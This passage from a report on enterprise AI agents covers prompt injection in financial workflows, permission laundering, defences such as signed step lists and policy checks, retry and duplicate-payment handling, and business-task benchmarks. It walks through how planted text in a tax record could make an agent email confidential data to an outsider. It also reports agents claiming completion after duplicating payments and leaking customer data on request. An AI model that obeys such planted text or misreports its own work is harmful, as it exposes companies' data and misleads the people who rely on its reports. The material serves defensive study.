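3. The Data Agent drafts the report. Finance staff review it, correct it and sign it off.
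4. The Control Agent collects the approved report.
5. The Control Agent submits the report to the executive committee.

An outsider's text can enter the workflow through the calendar request or the tax database. If the outsider forges the calendar request, the Control Agent may request more information than the report needs. In the paper's example, the Data Agent then opens a confidential purchase contract.

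The route through the tax database is longer. The outsider places text in a tax record, and the Data Agent copies it into the draft. The reviewers miss it. When the Control Agent collects the report, it treats the text as an instruction and emails confidential data to the outsider.

This scenario is hypothetical, and Weng and colleagues did not test whether finance staff would miss such text. Staff plausibly would, because they look for wrong figures and may never see white text. Their approval could make matters worse, since a signed-off report looks safe to everyone who handles it later.

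### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing data.

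Hardy argues that the compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The Control Agent is in the same position because it is allowed to send documents on the company's behalf and takes in text from both employees and strangers.

Some cases are easy to prevent. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent that is allowed to open it for everyone's salaries. A platform can detect this by comparing the employee's access rights with the agent's, and delegated access avoids it altogether.

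Delegated access doesn't protect the financial-report workflow. The employee responsible for the report may read the payroll and send email, so an agent with exactly her rights can email the payroll to anyone. The attacker who wrote the hostile text has no account, so there are no rights to compare with the agent's.

Valid tokens don't prevent this either, because an authorized agent can still be put to an unintended use, as *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. The service can confirm who is calling, but it receives no information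 showing that a stranger's message prompted the payment.

Hardy's remedy was to replace general permissions with capabilities, which are references that each identify one resource and grant access to it. In the report workflow, the Control Agent would have a tool that submits documents to the executive committee but no general email account, so hostile text could not cause it to email anyone else. Any company can do this with existing technology. It is less useful for an agent that has to write to many different people, such as the one that handles supplier invoices.

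### A signed list of steps

Weng and colleagues assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model. They designed their system, Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), to limit what a misled model can do.

1. An employee writes the workflow as a list of blocks. The financial report has six: the full instructions, the handover to the Data Agent, the retrieval of three sets of records for one quarter, the pause for a finance reviewer, the collection of the approved report, and its submission to two named recipients. From the second block on, each block is a template that names an operation and limits its arguments.

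2. Software links the blocks, starting with the last. It uses a hash, a short value calculated from data that changes if any part of the data changes. Each block contains the hash of the next one:

```
block 6 = template 6 + zeros
block i = template i + hash(block i+1)    for i = 5, 4, 3, 2, 1
```

3. The employee signs the hash of block 1 together with the number of blocks. Because of the links, this one signature covers all six blocks, and any later change to their content or order will show.

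4. When the workflow runs, a controller outside the model checks the signature. It then checks and releases one block at a time.

5. The model proposes a tool call for the current block. The controller runs the call only if the tool and its arguments match the template, and only then moves on to the next block.

6. If the call doesn't match, the controller refuses it and records the refusal. Completed steps stay as they are.

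The purchase contract is not among the three sets of records in block 3, so the controller would refuse to open it. It would also refuse the email to the outsider, because no block allows it.

The controller compares arguments according to their type. An account number must match exactly, but the lines of an itemised invoice can be in any order. The controller still counts duplicates, so two identical charges don't match a single charge.

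The system suits only work whose steps an employee can list in advance, and Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents such as research assistants. The supplier-invoice agent would be difficult to accommodate because it questions the buyer only after finding a mismatch, so the employee would have to sign a separate list of steps for each possible outcome. This brings back much of the rigidity of fixed automation, although the model can still read documents and fill in permitted values.

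The system also depends on the employee's signing key staying secret. In an experiment with several cooperating agents, *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) found that a signed token alone did not contain an attacker who had the signing secret, but an independent policy check did. That result comes from a single run, but it is a good reason not to rely on signatures alone.

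### What the tests found

The main test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted text tries to divert agents from their tasks. Weng and colleagues ran four models with and without NCS:

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with NCS | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with NCS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% |
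| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% |

The remaining 8.3% came from a task in which the attack counted as successful if the model mentioned a certain hotel. NCS controls tool calls, not what the model writes, so planted text could still change a sentence or a figure in the financial report, and only the reviewers could catch it.

These models are much older than the best ones of late 2026, and GPT-5 Reasoning resisted every attack in this test without help. But a low attack success rate can be misleading. In 85 further cases, the planted text targeted the payee, account or amount instead of the agent's tool. GPT-5 Reasoning made the wrong payment in only 9.4% of them, mostly because it produced a usable tool call in just 12 cases. It used the attacker's values in 8 of those 12. With NCS, no model made a wrong payment.

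That perfect score follows almost directly from the test's design, because the researchers had signed the correct payee and amount in advance and the controller only had to reject anything different. In practice, an employee often doesn't know the amount when she signs the list, so the template has to allow a range. If it allowed payments of up to 20,000 euros to any approved supplier, planted text could still lead the agent to pay 12,400 euros instead of 11,400.

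The loss of performance was clearest in TheAgentCompany, a simulated office with longer tasks. In 30 tasks without an attack, NCS lowered the overall utility score from 49.0% to 40.5% and the share of fully completed tasks from 16.7% to 13.3%. When the researchers planted hostile files, the unprotected agent followed the instructions in them in 6 of the 30 tasks, and the protected agent in none. Under attack, the protected agent also completed more tasks, 13.3% against 3.3%, although its overall utility score was still lower.

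Checking the signature and all the blocks takes less than 1.2 milliseconds. But a run under attack took about 18 times as long, because the agent had to plan again after each refusal. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use this to slow a company's work.

It is less clear that a company needs the signatures. Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls with written policies, also stopped every attack when both systems used Kimi 2.6. NCS completed more of the banking tasks under attack (86.8% against 77.1%), but Progent completed more of the office tasks (88.0% against 76.0%). Progent let some attacks through with weaker models because those models wrote its policies and left them too loose. The evidence therefore supports fixed limits that people set outside the model more than it supports any one way of enforcing them.

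### Checking each action against a policy

Three other papers describe policy checks that examine each action as the agent proposes it, so nobody has to list the whole workflow in advance.

**Six stages of validation.** Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe 85 tools for agents in a system that manages work orders for chains of stores. Every call passes through six stages:

1. The schema check confirms that the request has the right fields and types of data.
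2. The capability check confirms that the agent's role may use the tool.
3. The scope check limits the objects the tool may touch. An agent working for a store manager can search only that store's tickets.
4. The risk check adjusts the tool's basic risk level to the circumstances.
5. The approval stage stops a risky call until a person accepts it. The system saves the exact request, so the agent can't change it after approval.
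6. The system executes the call.

The risk check gives each tool a starting score of 0 for low risk, 1 for medium, 2 for high or 3 for critical. It adds a point for each of several conditions, such as more than ten affected objects, more than five items in a batch, or no way to undo the action. It subtracts a point if the action affects a single object, and another if the action stays within the agent's own store. A total of 2 or more requires approval.

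If an agent creates 50 tickets with a low-risk tool, the number of objects and the size of the batch add two points, so the agent needs approval if the tickets cover several stores. If they are all for its own store, the total falls to 1 and the call goes ahead. The same scoring would let the agent email the stolen payroll without approval, unless the company had rated the email tool as high-risk from the start. The email gains a point because it can't be undone but loses one because it affects only one object, and none of the conditions concerns confidential content or an outside recipient.

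In a test with 50 tasks, agents completed 44 with the redesigned tools and 32 with ordinary APIs. Errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, but the average task took 4.6 seconds instead of 3.1 and used 37% more tokens. Pan and Hou state that the design saves time and tokens per task once they count the avoided retries, which contradicts these measurements. Over four weeks of real use, the system escalated 23 of 1,247 changes unnecessarily. The paper gives no figure for harmful changes the system let through.

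In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) let the model choose only from typed actions that the business application has defined. Each action has a contract that specifies the required data, the permission needed, the validation rules and the code that carries it out. The system hides any action the current user may not perform, checks the data before execution, and asks a person to confirm sensitive work.

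The researchers ran 25 scenarios in client-management software, using GPT-4o-mini. The full system completed 23 tasks with no harmful changes. With the permission filter, validation and confirmation switched off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong client's records twice. In one scenario, a user asked to change John's phone number in a workspace with three clients called John. The user had permission and the data was valid, so every remaining check let the change through. The full system listed the three Johns and asked which one the user meant.

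That question is a useful safeguard, but the gap between 23 and 17 probably overstates the value of the whole system. The stripped-down version failed every multi-step task, apparently because it sent all the actions in quick succession. An ordinary agent would wait for the new client's record before creating an invoice.

**Allow, review or deny.** Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, reduce every decision to three outcomes. Their software finds all the rules that match a proposed action and applies them in a fixed order:

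- If any matching rule forbids the action, the software denies it.
- Otherwise, the software sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
- In all remaining cases, it allows the action.

The order prevents a permissive rule from cancelling a prohibition. If one rule lets the Control Agent email reports and another forbids sending secret data outside the company, the prohibition applies. Evidence has to be of the right type, so no number of irrelevant documents can replace a missing approval. Some actions, such as installing new software on a live system, go to a person even when the evidence is in order.

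Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the software on 60,000 generated cases. It made the right decision in 98.88% of them and never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent for review. It wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases when they removed the evidence requirement, and 21.2% when they stopped giving prohibitions priority.

They also wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law and had two people judge them independently. The two agreed on every case: 80 actions to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave Govern matched them in 120 cases. It sent the other 30 actions for review, although both people would have allowed them. The software again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it held up 37.5% of the 80 acceptable actions. At that rate, reviewers may start to approve requests without reading them.

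Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same 150 cases, agreed with the two people on 146. It allowed nothing improper either, though it sent three actions for review that it should have denied. The researchers never tested Gemma on manipulated requests, and hostile text can mislead a model that reads it while judging an action, so these results don't show that a model could safely replace the rules. A model could help the company find rules that are too strict, while fixed software makes the final decision.

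### Who wrote the test cases

Each team tested its own system, and the tests differ in how much the team controlled:

| Paper | Test cases | Who decided what was correct | Attempts to manipulate the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Public benchmarks, partly adapted | The benchmarks, and values the team signed in advance | Yes |
| Pan and Hou | 50 tasks the team selected | Two human evaluators | No |
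| Sohail and Haider | 25 scenarios the team wrote | The team, before the test | No |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | 60,000 cases from the team's generator | A program following the same kind of rules as the software | Yes |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | 150 cases the team wrote | Two independent people | No |

The 60,000 cases are the largest set but the least informative about real companies, because the program that supplied the correct answers used the same ideas about evidence and review as the software under test. The high score shows that the software applies its rules consistently, even when a request contains forged or outdated evidence, but not that the rules are right. When people supplied the correct answers, accuracy fell to 80%.

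Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once. One run is enough to test a filter that removes forbidden actions by code, because it gives the same result every time. Their system's handling of ambiguous names also depends on what the model does. It worked in three of four cases, but four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Business rules that software can't check

Software can easily enforce a 50-euro limit on price differences, but it can't establish whether a buyer understood the question when she confirmed a price, or whether a report gives the committee a fair picture. A company can require someone's approval on such questions, but the software then checks only that the approval exists.

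Even with a clear rule, VeriWeave Govern can deny the transfer of secret data only if the data is labeled secret. A payroll database may have that label, but a paragraph that the Data Agent writes from payroll data has none unless the agent or other software adds one. If the agent adds it, planted text can influence the label.

### When every step is permitted but the sequence is harmful

The Data Agent's job includes reading the payroll, and the Control Agent's includes sending documents, but sending the payroll to an outsider causes harm. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives a simpler version: one tool reads an internal file, another sends data to a website, and each passes its own security check. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this "permission laundering".

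Checking the destination against a short list of approved recipients would stop the email, but it would not stop an agent from posting the payroll to an approved supplier's ticketing system. To detect that, the software has to connect the post to the agent's earlier reading of the payroll. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a rule of this kind. The rule allowed a database query and an update to an outside project-management service separately, but blocked the update when it would have carried records from the query.

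NCS is the only one of the four systems that fixes the order of the steps. That prevents an agent from inventing a harmful sequence, but an employee can still sign one by mistake. In the report workflow, block 3 reads the payroll and block 6 sends the report to two recipients. If the report includes individual salaries and one recipient is not allowed to see them, the workflow discloses them even though every step matches its template. Pan and Hou leave the safety of combined tool calls to future work.

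Even software that follows a whole run can't detect some kinds of harm. Suppose an agent gives a manager the total pay of a team of eight on Monday, and the total for seven of them on Tuesday. Each answer is harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other reveals the eighth person's pay. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect violations that exist only in the relation between runs, unless it also flags runs that comply with the policy.

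Checking sequences also requires a complete record of earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore adds the result "unknown" for cases where the record has gaps. Gaps are likely when the payroll, the report and the email are on platforms from different vendors, and a check in front of the email system has no record of which database the text came from. The company must then either block these cases, which stops legitimate work, or send them to reviewers who already receive too many requests.

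## A supplier payment that fails halfway: retries, duplicates and reversal

A dropped connection can leave a company's records inconsistent even when there is no attacker and the agent makes no mistake. In the pump-parts example, the agent has posted the corrected invoice for 11,400 euros, and the accounting system has confirmed the entry. The agent then asks the payment platform to schedule the transfer, but the request times out, meaning the agent stops waiting without receiving an answer.

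### What a timeout can hide

The accounting system shows the same thing in every case, an invoice that is posted and unpaid. The payment platform may be in any of four states:

| What happened at the payment platform | If the agent sends the request again | If the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | One payment, as intended | The supplier gets no money |
| The platform accepted the request, but its reply got lost | Two payments | One payment, which the books don't show |
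| The platform is still processing the request and will accept it later | Two payments | One payment, which the books don't show |
| The platform rejected the request, but its reply got lost | Another rejection | The supplier gets no money |

A program that simply retries is right in the first case but pays twice in the second and third. The clerk might notice two identical instructions waiting for her approval, but only if she sees them together.

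An agent can check the list of recent payments before it retries. This separates the first case from the second but doesn't help with the third, because a request still in progress isn't on the list yet.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that an agent can't rule out both missed and duplicate payments just by checking whether a request went through. Suppose the agent still completes the payment within ten minutes when its first request is lost. To do that, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the first request did arrive but takes an hour to process, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten minutes as if the request had been lost, so it resends and the company pays twice. The agent can avoid this by waiting if the platform guarantees a maximum processing time, but few platforms do.

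Li also measured how often agents cause duplicates. The tests used six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing, and a hidden record of every action that took effect. Across 25,930 runs, Li varied the model, the surrounding software and the type of fault. When told to do everything exactly once, the six strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs where just the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was slow, they repeated it in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

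An incomplete list of past actions can be worse than none. When the service offered no list, agents mostly asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of actions. They duplicated 28% when they could read an up-to-date list. Automatic retries, which many programming libraries perform without any signal to the model, cut the share of runs with exactly one correct action from 72% to 50%.

### Durable execution

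The agent's own program may also crash. If it restarts from the beginning, it could post the invoice twice. Durable execution prevents most such repeats by recording completed steps, so that a crashed workflow can resume where it stopped. The software company Temporal makes one widely used system for this, and says that OpenAI runs its Codex web agent on it (Temporal, 2025).

A Temporal program has two parts. The workflow code determines the order of the work, while "activities" do everything that involves the outside world, including requests to platforms and calls to the language model. Temporal saves the result of each activity in an event history. For the supplier invoice, the end of that history might look like this:

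```
ask model          → post the corrected invoice
post invoice       → posted, 11,400 euros
ask model          → schedule the payment
schedule payment   → started, no result
```

After a crash, another machine runs the workflow code from the start. Whenever the code reaches an activity with a saved result, Temporal returns that result and skips the activity, so the code reaches the payment without posting the invoice again. This works only if the code follows the same steps each time it runs with the same history, so Temporal doesn't let it read the clock or draw a random number directly.

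A language model doesn't meet that condition, because it may give a different answer on a second run. Temporal describes a travel agent program that books flights to Whistler and crashes before it looks for hotels. After a restart from scratch, the model's answer is Japan, and somebody has to cancel the Whistler flights. Temporal avoids this by treating each model call as an activity, so a replay reuses the recorded answers and calls the model only from the point of the crash onwards.

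Replay preserves bad decisions too. If the model misread the invoice before the crash, the resumed workflow continues with the same mistake. Saved data can also become outdated, so a workflow that has waited four days for the buyer should read the order again before it pays.

Durable execution doesn't establish whether the payment went through. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a machine that completes an activity but crashes before reporting the result. The history then contains no result, so Temporal runs the activity again, which can charge a customer twice. Temporal guarantees that the activity will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the activity may run several times. A client that loses the ID of an MCP task has a similar problem.

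### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. If the payment platform has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise it makes the payment and stores the key. This makes a retry safe in all four cases in the table. If the original request is just slow, the platform makes the payment for whichever copy it handles first, and the other copy has no effect.

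When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents used keys inconsistently. In tests with slow requests, agents retried with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate. Ordinary software should therefore create the key and prevent the model from changing it.

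Platforms also treat keys differently. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the older version of the payment company's API stores the first response, even a server error, and returns it to every retry with the same key. An agent that tries to get past the error with a new key may pay twice. The newer version tries to complete the failed work instead. The older version also rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed, which would catch an agent that retried with 12,400 euros.

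Idempotency keys expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* gives a limit of 48 hours, and Chargebee, a billing platform, recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes. Suppose the payment request times out on Friday at 16:00 and the clerk restarts the workflow on Monday at 9:00. After 65 hours, any of the three might treat the old key as new and accept a second payment. By then the original request has almost certainly finished, so the workflow should search the list of payments before it sends another request.

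The choice of key determines which repeats the platform can recognise. Temporal suggests combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity. That key stays the same through every retry but changes if an employee starts a second run for the same invoice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time period, so a retry just after the period ends would get a new key. Pan and Hou calculate it from selected fields of the request and recognise repeats for 24 hours. Their method would catch the second run, but it could also suppress a legitimate second payment of the same amount unless the fields included the invoice number. For a supplier payment, a good key combines the supplier's number, the invoice number and, if the invoice is paid in instalments,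 a number for each instalment.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment but may not show whether the first went through. Song Xu (2026) tested duplicate prevention and outcome recovery separately in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses to 24 constructed cases against a small test database and interrupted the program at chosen points, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The full system recorded each action before sending it, used keys, and checked the database after a crash to see what had taken effect. It repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. With the check after a crash disabled, the system still caused no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that came just after the action. In the invoice example, the company wouldn't pay twice, but it couldn't tell the supplier whether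 it had paid.

The full system handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On Windows it handled 3 instead of 21, which is still plenty for supplier invoices. Failures to save its own records were a bigger problem and left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because the system did not mark an action as complete without evidence. Because the trials repeated a small number of cases, the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

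A platform that doesn't accept keys can still reject some repeated requests. In another test with lost or late replies, Xu's simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change in a case's status, because the database checked the old status first and rejected the second request. An accounting system could block duplicate payments the same way, by refusing to release a payment for an invoice already marked "payment scheduled".

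### Sagas and compensation

Sometimes a workflow can't continue. The payment platform may reject the transfer because the supplier has closed its account, or the buyer may cancel the order after the agent has posted the invoice. The company then needs a compensating action, which offsets a step that has already been completed.

The idea goes back to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, a report from Princeton University about long database transactions. A transaction that runs for hours usually locks the records it uses and makes shorter ones wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing it into smaller transactions T1 to Tn, each of which finishes and releases its records before the next begins. They called the whole sequence a saga. Each step T has a compensating transaction C, except the last, which needs none because its success completes the saga. The system guarantees that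 it will run one of these two sequences:

```
T1, T2, ..., Tn
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1      for some j from 0 to n − 1
```

If a five-step saga fails at the fourth step, the system has completed T1, T2 and T3, so it runs C3, C2 and C1.

Compensation cancels the effect of a step without restoring the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a transaction reserves a seat on a flight, and a compensating transaction later cancels the reservation. The compensating transaction subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't put back the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Accountants do something similar when they offset a wrong invoice with a credit note or a reversing entry and leave both entries in the books.

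After a payment timeout, the workflow first has to establish whether the payment went through. Reversing the invoice would be wrong in either case. If the payment went through, the company would have paid an invoice that its books no longer show as owed. If it failed, the posted invoice is still correct, because the company owes the supplier 11,400 euros. Cancelling the payment while its state is unknown isn't safe either, because the cancellation may arrive before a slow payment request, when there is nothing to cancel yet. The better remedy is to complete the missing steps, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery. It requires saved progress, as in durable execution, and steps that will eventually succeed. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* likewise treats compensation as a last resort after retries and alternative routes.

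Compensation can itself fail, for instance because the accounting period has closed. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest running a second version of the compensating program or having a programmer repair the first. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical. Microsoft advises companies to record the compensation's progress, make each step safe to repeat, and alert a person with details of the error if retries don't help.

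When an agent runs the workflow, somebody also has to decide which action compensates for which. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to plans made by several agents. It stores the dependencies between operations and uses them to order the reversals. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using model prompts to find the compensating operation for each tool, because the model may invent one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead makes compensation part of the policy, so that a rule permitting an action also specifies how to offset it. That suits bookkeeping, because an accountant can decide once how to correct a wrongly posted invoice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

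### Putting irreversible steps last

Some actions have no good compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. For a mistaken letter, they suggest sending a second letter, and for a mistaken cheque, telling the bank to stop payment. Once a bank transfer has settled, the company may have to ask the supplier to return the money.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides a workflow at the pivot, the point of no return. Steps before the pivot must have a compensation. Steps after it must be safe to retry, because the workflow can now only go forward. The last part of the invoice workflow would look like this, with a payment notice to the supplier added at the end:

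| Step | Position | What to do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post the invoice | Before the pivot | Make a reversing entry |
| Schedule the payment | Before the pivot | Cancel the instruction |
| Compare amount and bank details, get the clerk's approval | Before the pivot | Stop and compensate for the earlier steps |
| Release the payment | Pivot | Establish the outcome, then retry with the same key if necessary |
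| Mark the invoice as paid | After the pivot | Retry |
| Email the payment notice | After the pivot | Retry with a key, or check the sent folder first |

The order matters most for the payment and the email. If the agent emailed the notice first and the clerk then rejected the payment, the supplier would have written notice of a payment that wasn't coming. The checks and the approval have to come before the release because they can't recover the money afterwards. Waiting a few hours between approval and release would also give the company time to cancel.

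The agent can't postpone every irreversible action. It has to question the buyer and request a corrected invoice before it can post anything. It can't unsend those messages, but an unnecessary question does little harm.

Several recent systems enforce this order in software. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and holds back the irreversible ones until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the transaction fails, Atomix discards the held-back calls and compensates for reversible actions where possible. In tests with injected faults, agents recovered cleanly more often, and Atomix added only microseconds per call. The protection depends on each action being classified correctly. If a developer lists a bank transfer as reversible, Atomix may execute it too early.

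*Cordon* (2026) also delays irreversible effects, but it waits until software has validated the whole task. Its evaluation covered 45 risky multi-tool workflows and five prepared rollback sequences. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) validates each round of work separately, and a round's effects spread only after it passes. Validating each round suits the supplier invoice better, because a system that held every message until the end would also hold the question to the buyer, and the agent can't finish without her answer.

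### The arithmetic of many steps

Long workflows fail more often than their individual steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

- At p = 0.99, the workflow succeeds in 82% of runs.
- At p = 0.95, it succeeds in 36%.

Retries help a great deal if the software notices the failures. Suppose that p = 0.95, that the software detects 80% of failures, and that it retries each of those once. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt or after a detected failure and a successful retry:

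```
0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988
0.988^20 ≈ 0.79
```

The workflow now succeeds in about 79% of runs instead of 36%. An 80% detection rate is optimistic for ordinary tools. In Pan and Hou's test, agents recovered from 2 of 16 errors with ordinary APIs and from 8 of 11 with tools designed for agents. At those recovery rates, the same 20 steps would succeed in 41% of runs with ordinary APIs and 76% with the agent tools. The samples are small, but the difference shows that success depends heavily on clear error messages and safe retries.

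The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and dropping it can move the result in either direction. Steps often fail together, for example when a token has expired or a platform is down. If all the failures fell in the same 5% of runs, each step would still have a 95% success rate, but 95% of the workflows would succeed instead of 36%. An early mistake, by contrast, lowers the workflow success rate. If the model misreads the supplier's name in step 1, the later steps may all run without an error and the payment may still go to the wrong company.

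A retry isn't independent of the first attempt either. Li ran 868 episodes a second time under identical conditions, and in 96% of them the result was the same: either both runs produced a duplicate or neither did. Some of these matches come from faults that no agent could have handled, but they also suggest that the same model tends to repeat its behavior in the same situation. If a retry succeeded only half the time, the 79% in the example would fall to 54%.

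The calculation also leaves out failures that nobody detects. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Retrying can't fix a double payment. To find one, the company has to compare its bank statement with its invoices, without relying on the agent's report.

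## How well agents complete business tasks, and how closely companies supervise them

A long workflow succeeds only if each step is reliable, and an agent's own report is weak evidence of that. Researchers get better evidence by giving agents tasks in simulated companies and checking the results. Scores on these tests have risen quickly since 2025. But in the main study of agents in real use, most agents worked for only a few steps before a person intervened.

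### Customer records: from answering questions to changing data

Salesforce researchers built one of the earlier tests, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They filled two Salesforce systems with invented data, one for a company that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a company that sells to consumers (54,569 records). Experienced professionals then tried the systems. About two thirds rated the first as realistic or highly realistic, and slightly fewer gave the second those ratings.

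The agents faced 19 kinds of task, such as choosing the right queue for a support case or finding an invalid product combination in a sales quote. When a single message contained the whole request, leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time. Success fell to about 35% in the multi-turn version, where another language model played a user who gave the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for them. Agents did best when they only had to apply defined workflow rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than 83% of those tasks in the single-turn version.

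The researchers also asked for information that the agents should have withheld, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales metrics or unpublished pricing rules. The agents almost never refused. Instructions in the prompt made them more careful but often worsened their ordinary work.

Delegated access would prevent some of these disclosures, but not when the agent needs the secret for its job, such as an unpublished discount rule it uses to prepare a quote.

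In CRMArena-Pro, agents could search the records with two query languages but couldn't change them, so a routing task ended when the agent named a queue. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) has 555 tasks in which agents talk to a user over several turns and change customer records under business rules. The sixteen systems tested completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, so even the best failed 91. The rise from 35% is only a rough sign of progress because the tasks differ from those of 2025. The leading systems had similar totals but differed sharply in cost and in the business areas where they were reliable, so a buyer should look at the results for its own kind of work.

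### Work across 47 applications

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, has published a test closer to the supplier-invoice example. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) contains tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and personnel, set in 47 simulated applications. The agent receives one instruction and can't ask questions. It has to find the right API operations among about 500 by keyword search, and it gets at most 50 rounds.

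Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one of its tasks, in which a sales team has closed a deal with Meridian Corp and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right people.

1. The customer database lists deals with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The agent must update only the first.
2. The deal is worth 120,000 euros, but the notice must state the amount in dollars. A spreadsheet contains an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the correct amount is $156,000.
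3. Another sheet classes the customer as mid-market in December and as enterprise in January. The newer entry applies.
4. The rule for notices is in an email that the agent has to find. Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and the support escalation team also needs a notice if the customer has a serious open case. There is such a case, but it is filed under the customer's parent company.

Software then inspects the applications and ignores the agent's closing message. The agent passes only if the right deal is marked as won, both teams received the correct notice, and three other teams received none. The last condition prevents an agent from passing by emailing everybody.

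In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks, at $1.80 each. That figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday office work, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models completed them too easily. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

By November the top scores were about five times as high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zapier has revised the benchmark since April, so corrected tasks may account for some of the rise. In early December, the best results for each business function were:

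| Function | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, tied with Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Personnel | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

The same model can appear to complete nearly all of its work or to succeed barely half the time, depending on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, separately runs Zapier's private tasks and gives partial credit. According to its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the 657 tasks contain nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 per task. Some checks are objectives the agent must achieve, and others are guardrails, conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break, such as that nothing has been sent to the wrong team.

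In late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page showed that Gemini 4 Carbon achieved 94% of the objectives. Its score fell to 77.8% once guardrail violations counted against it. Zapier's method, which accepts only tasks completed without errors, gives the 53.9% in Anthropic's table. The three figures come from separate runs, so they may not be exactly comparable, but one would expect this order when 18 things have to go right together. Partial credit is reasonable for an agent that drafts a list for an employee to finish. A company that lets an agent send notices or schedule payments by itself needs the strictest figure.

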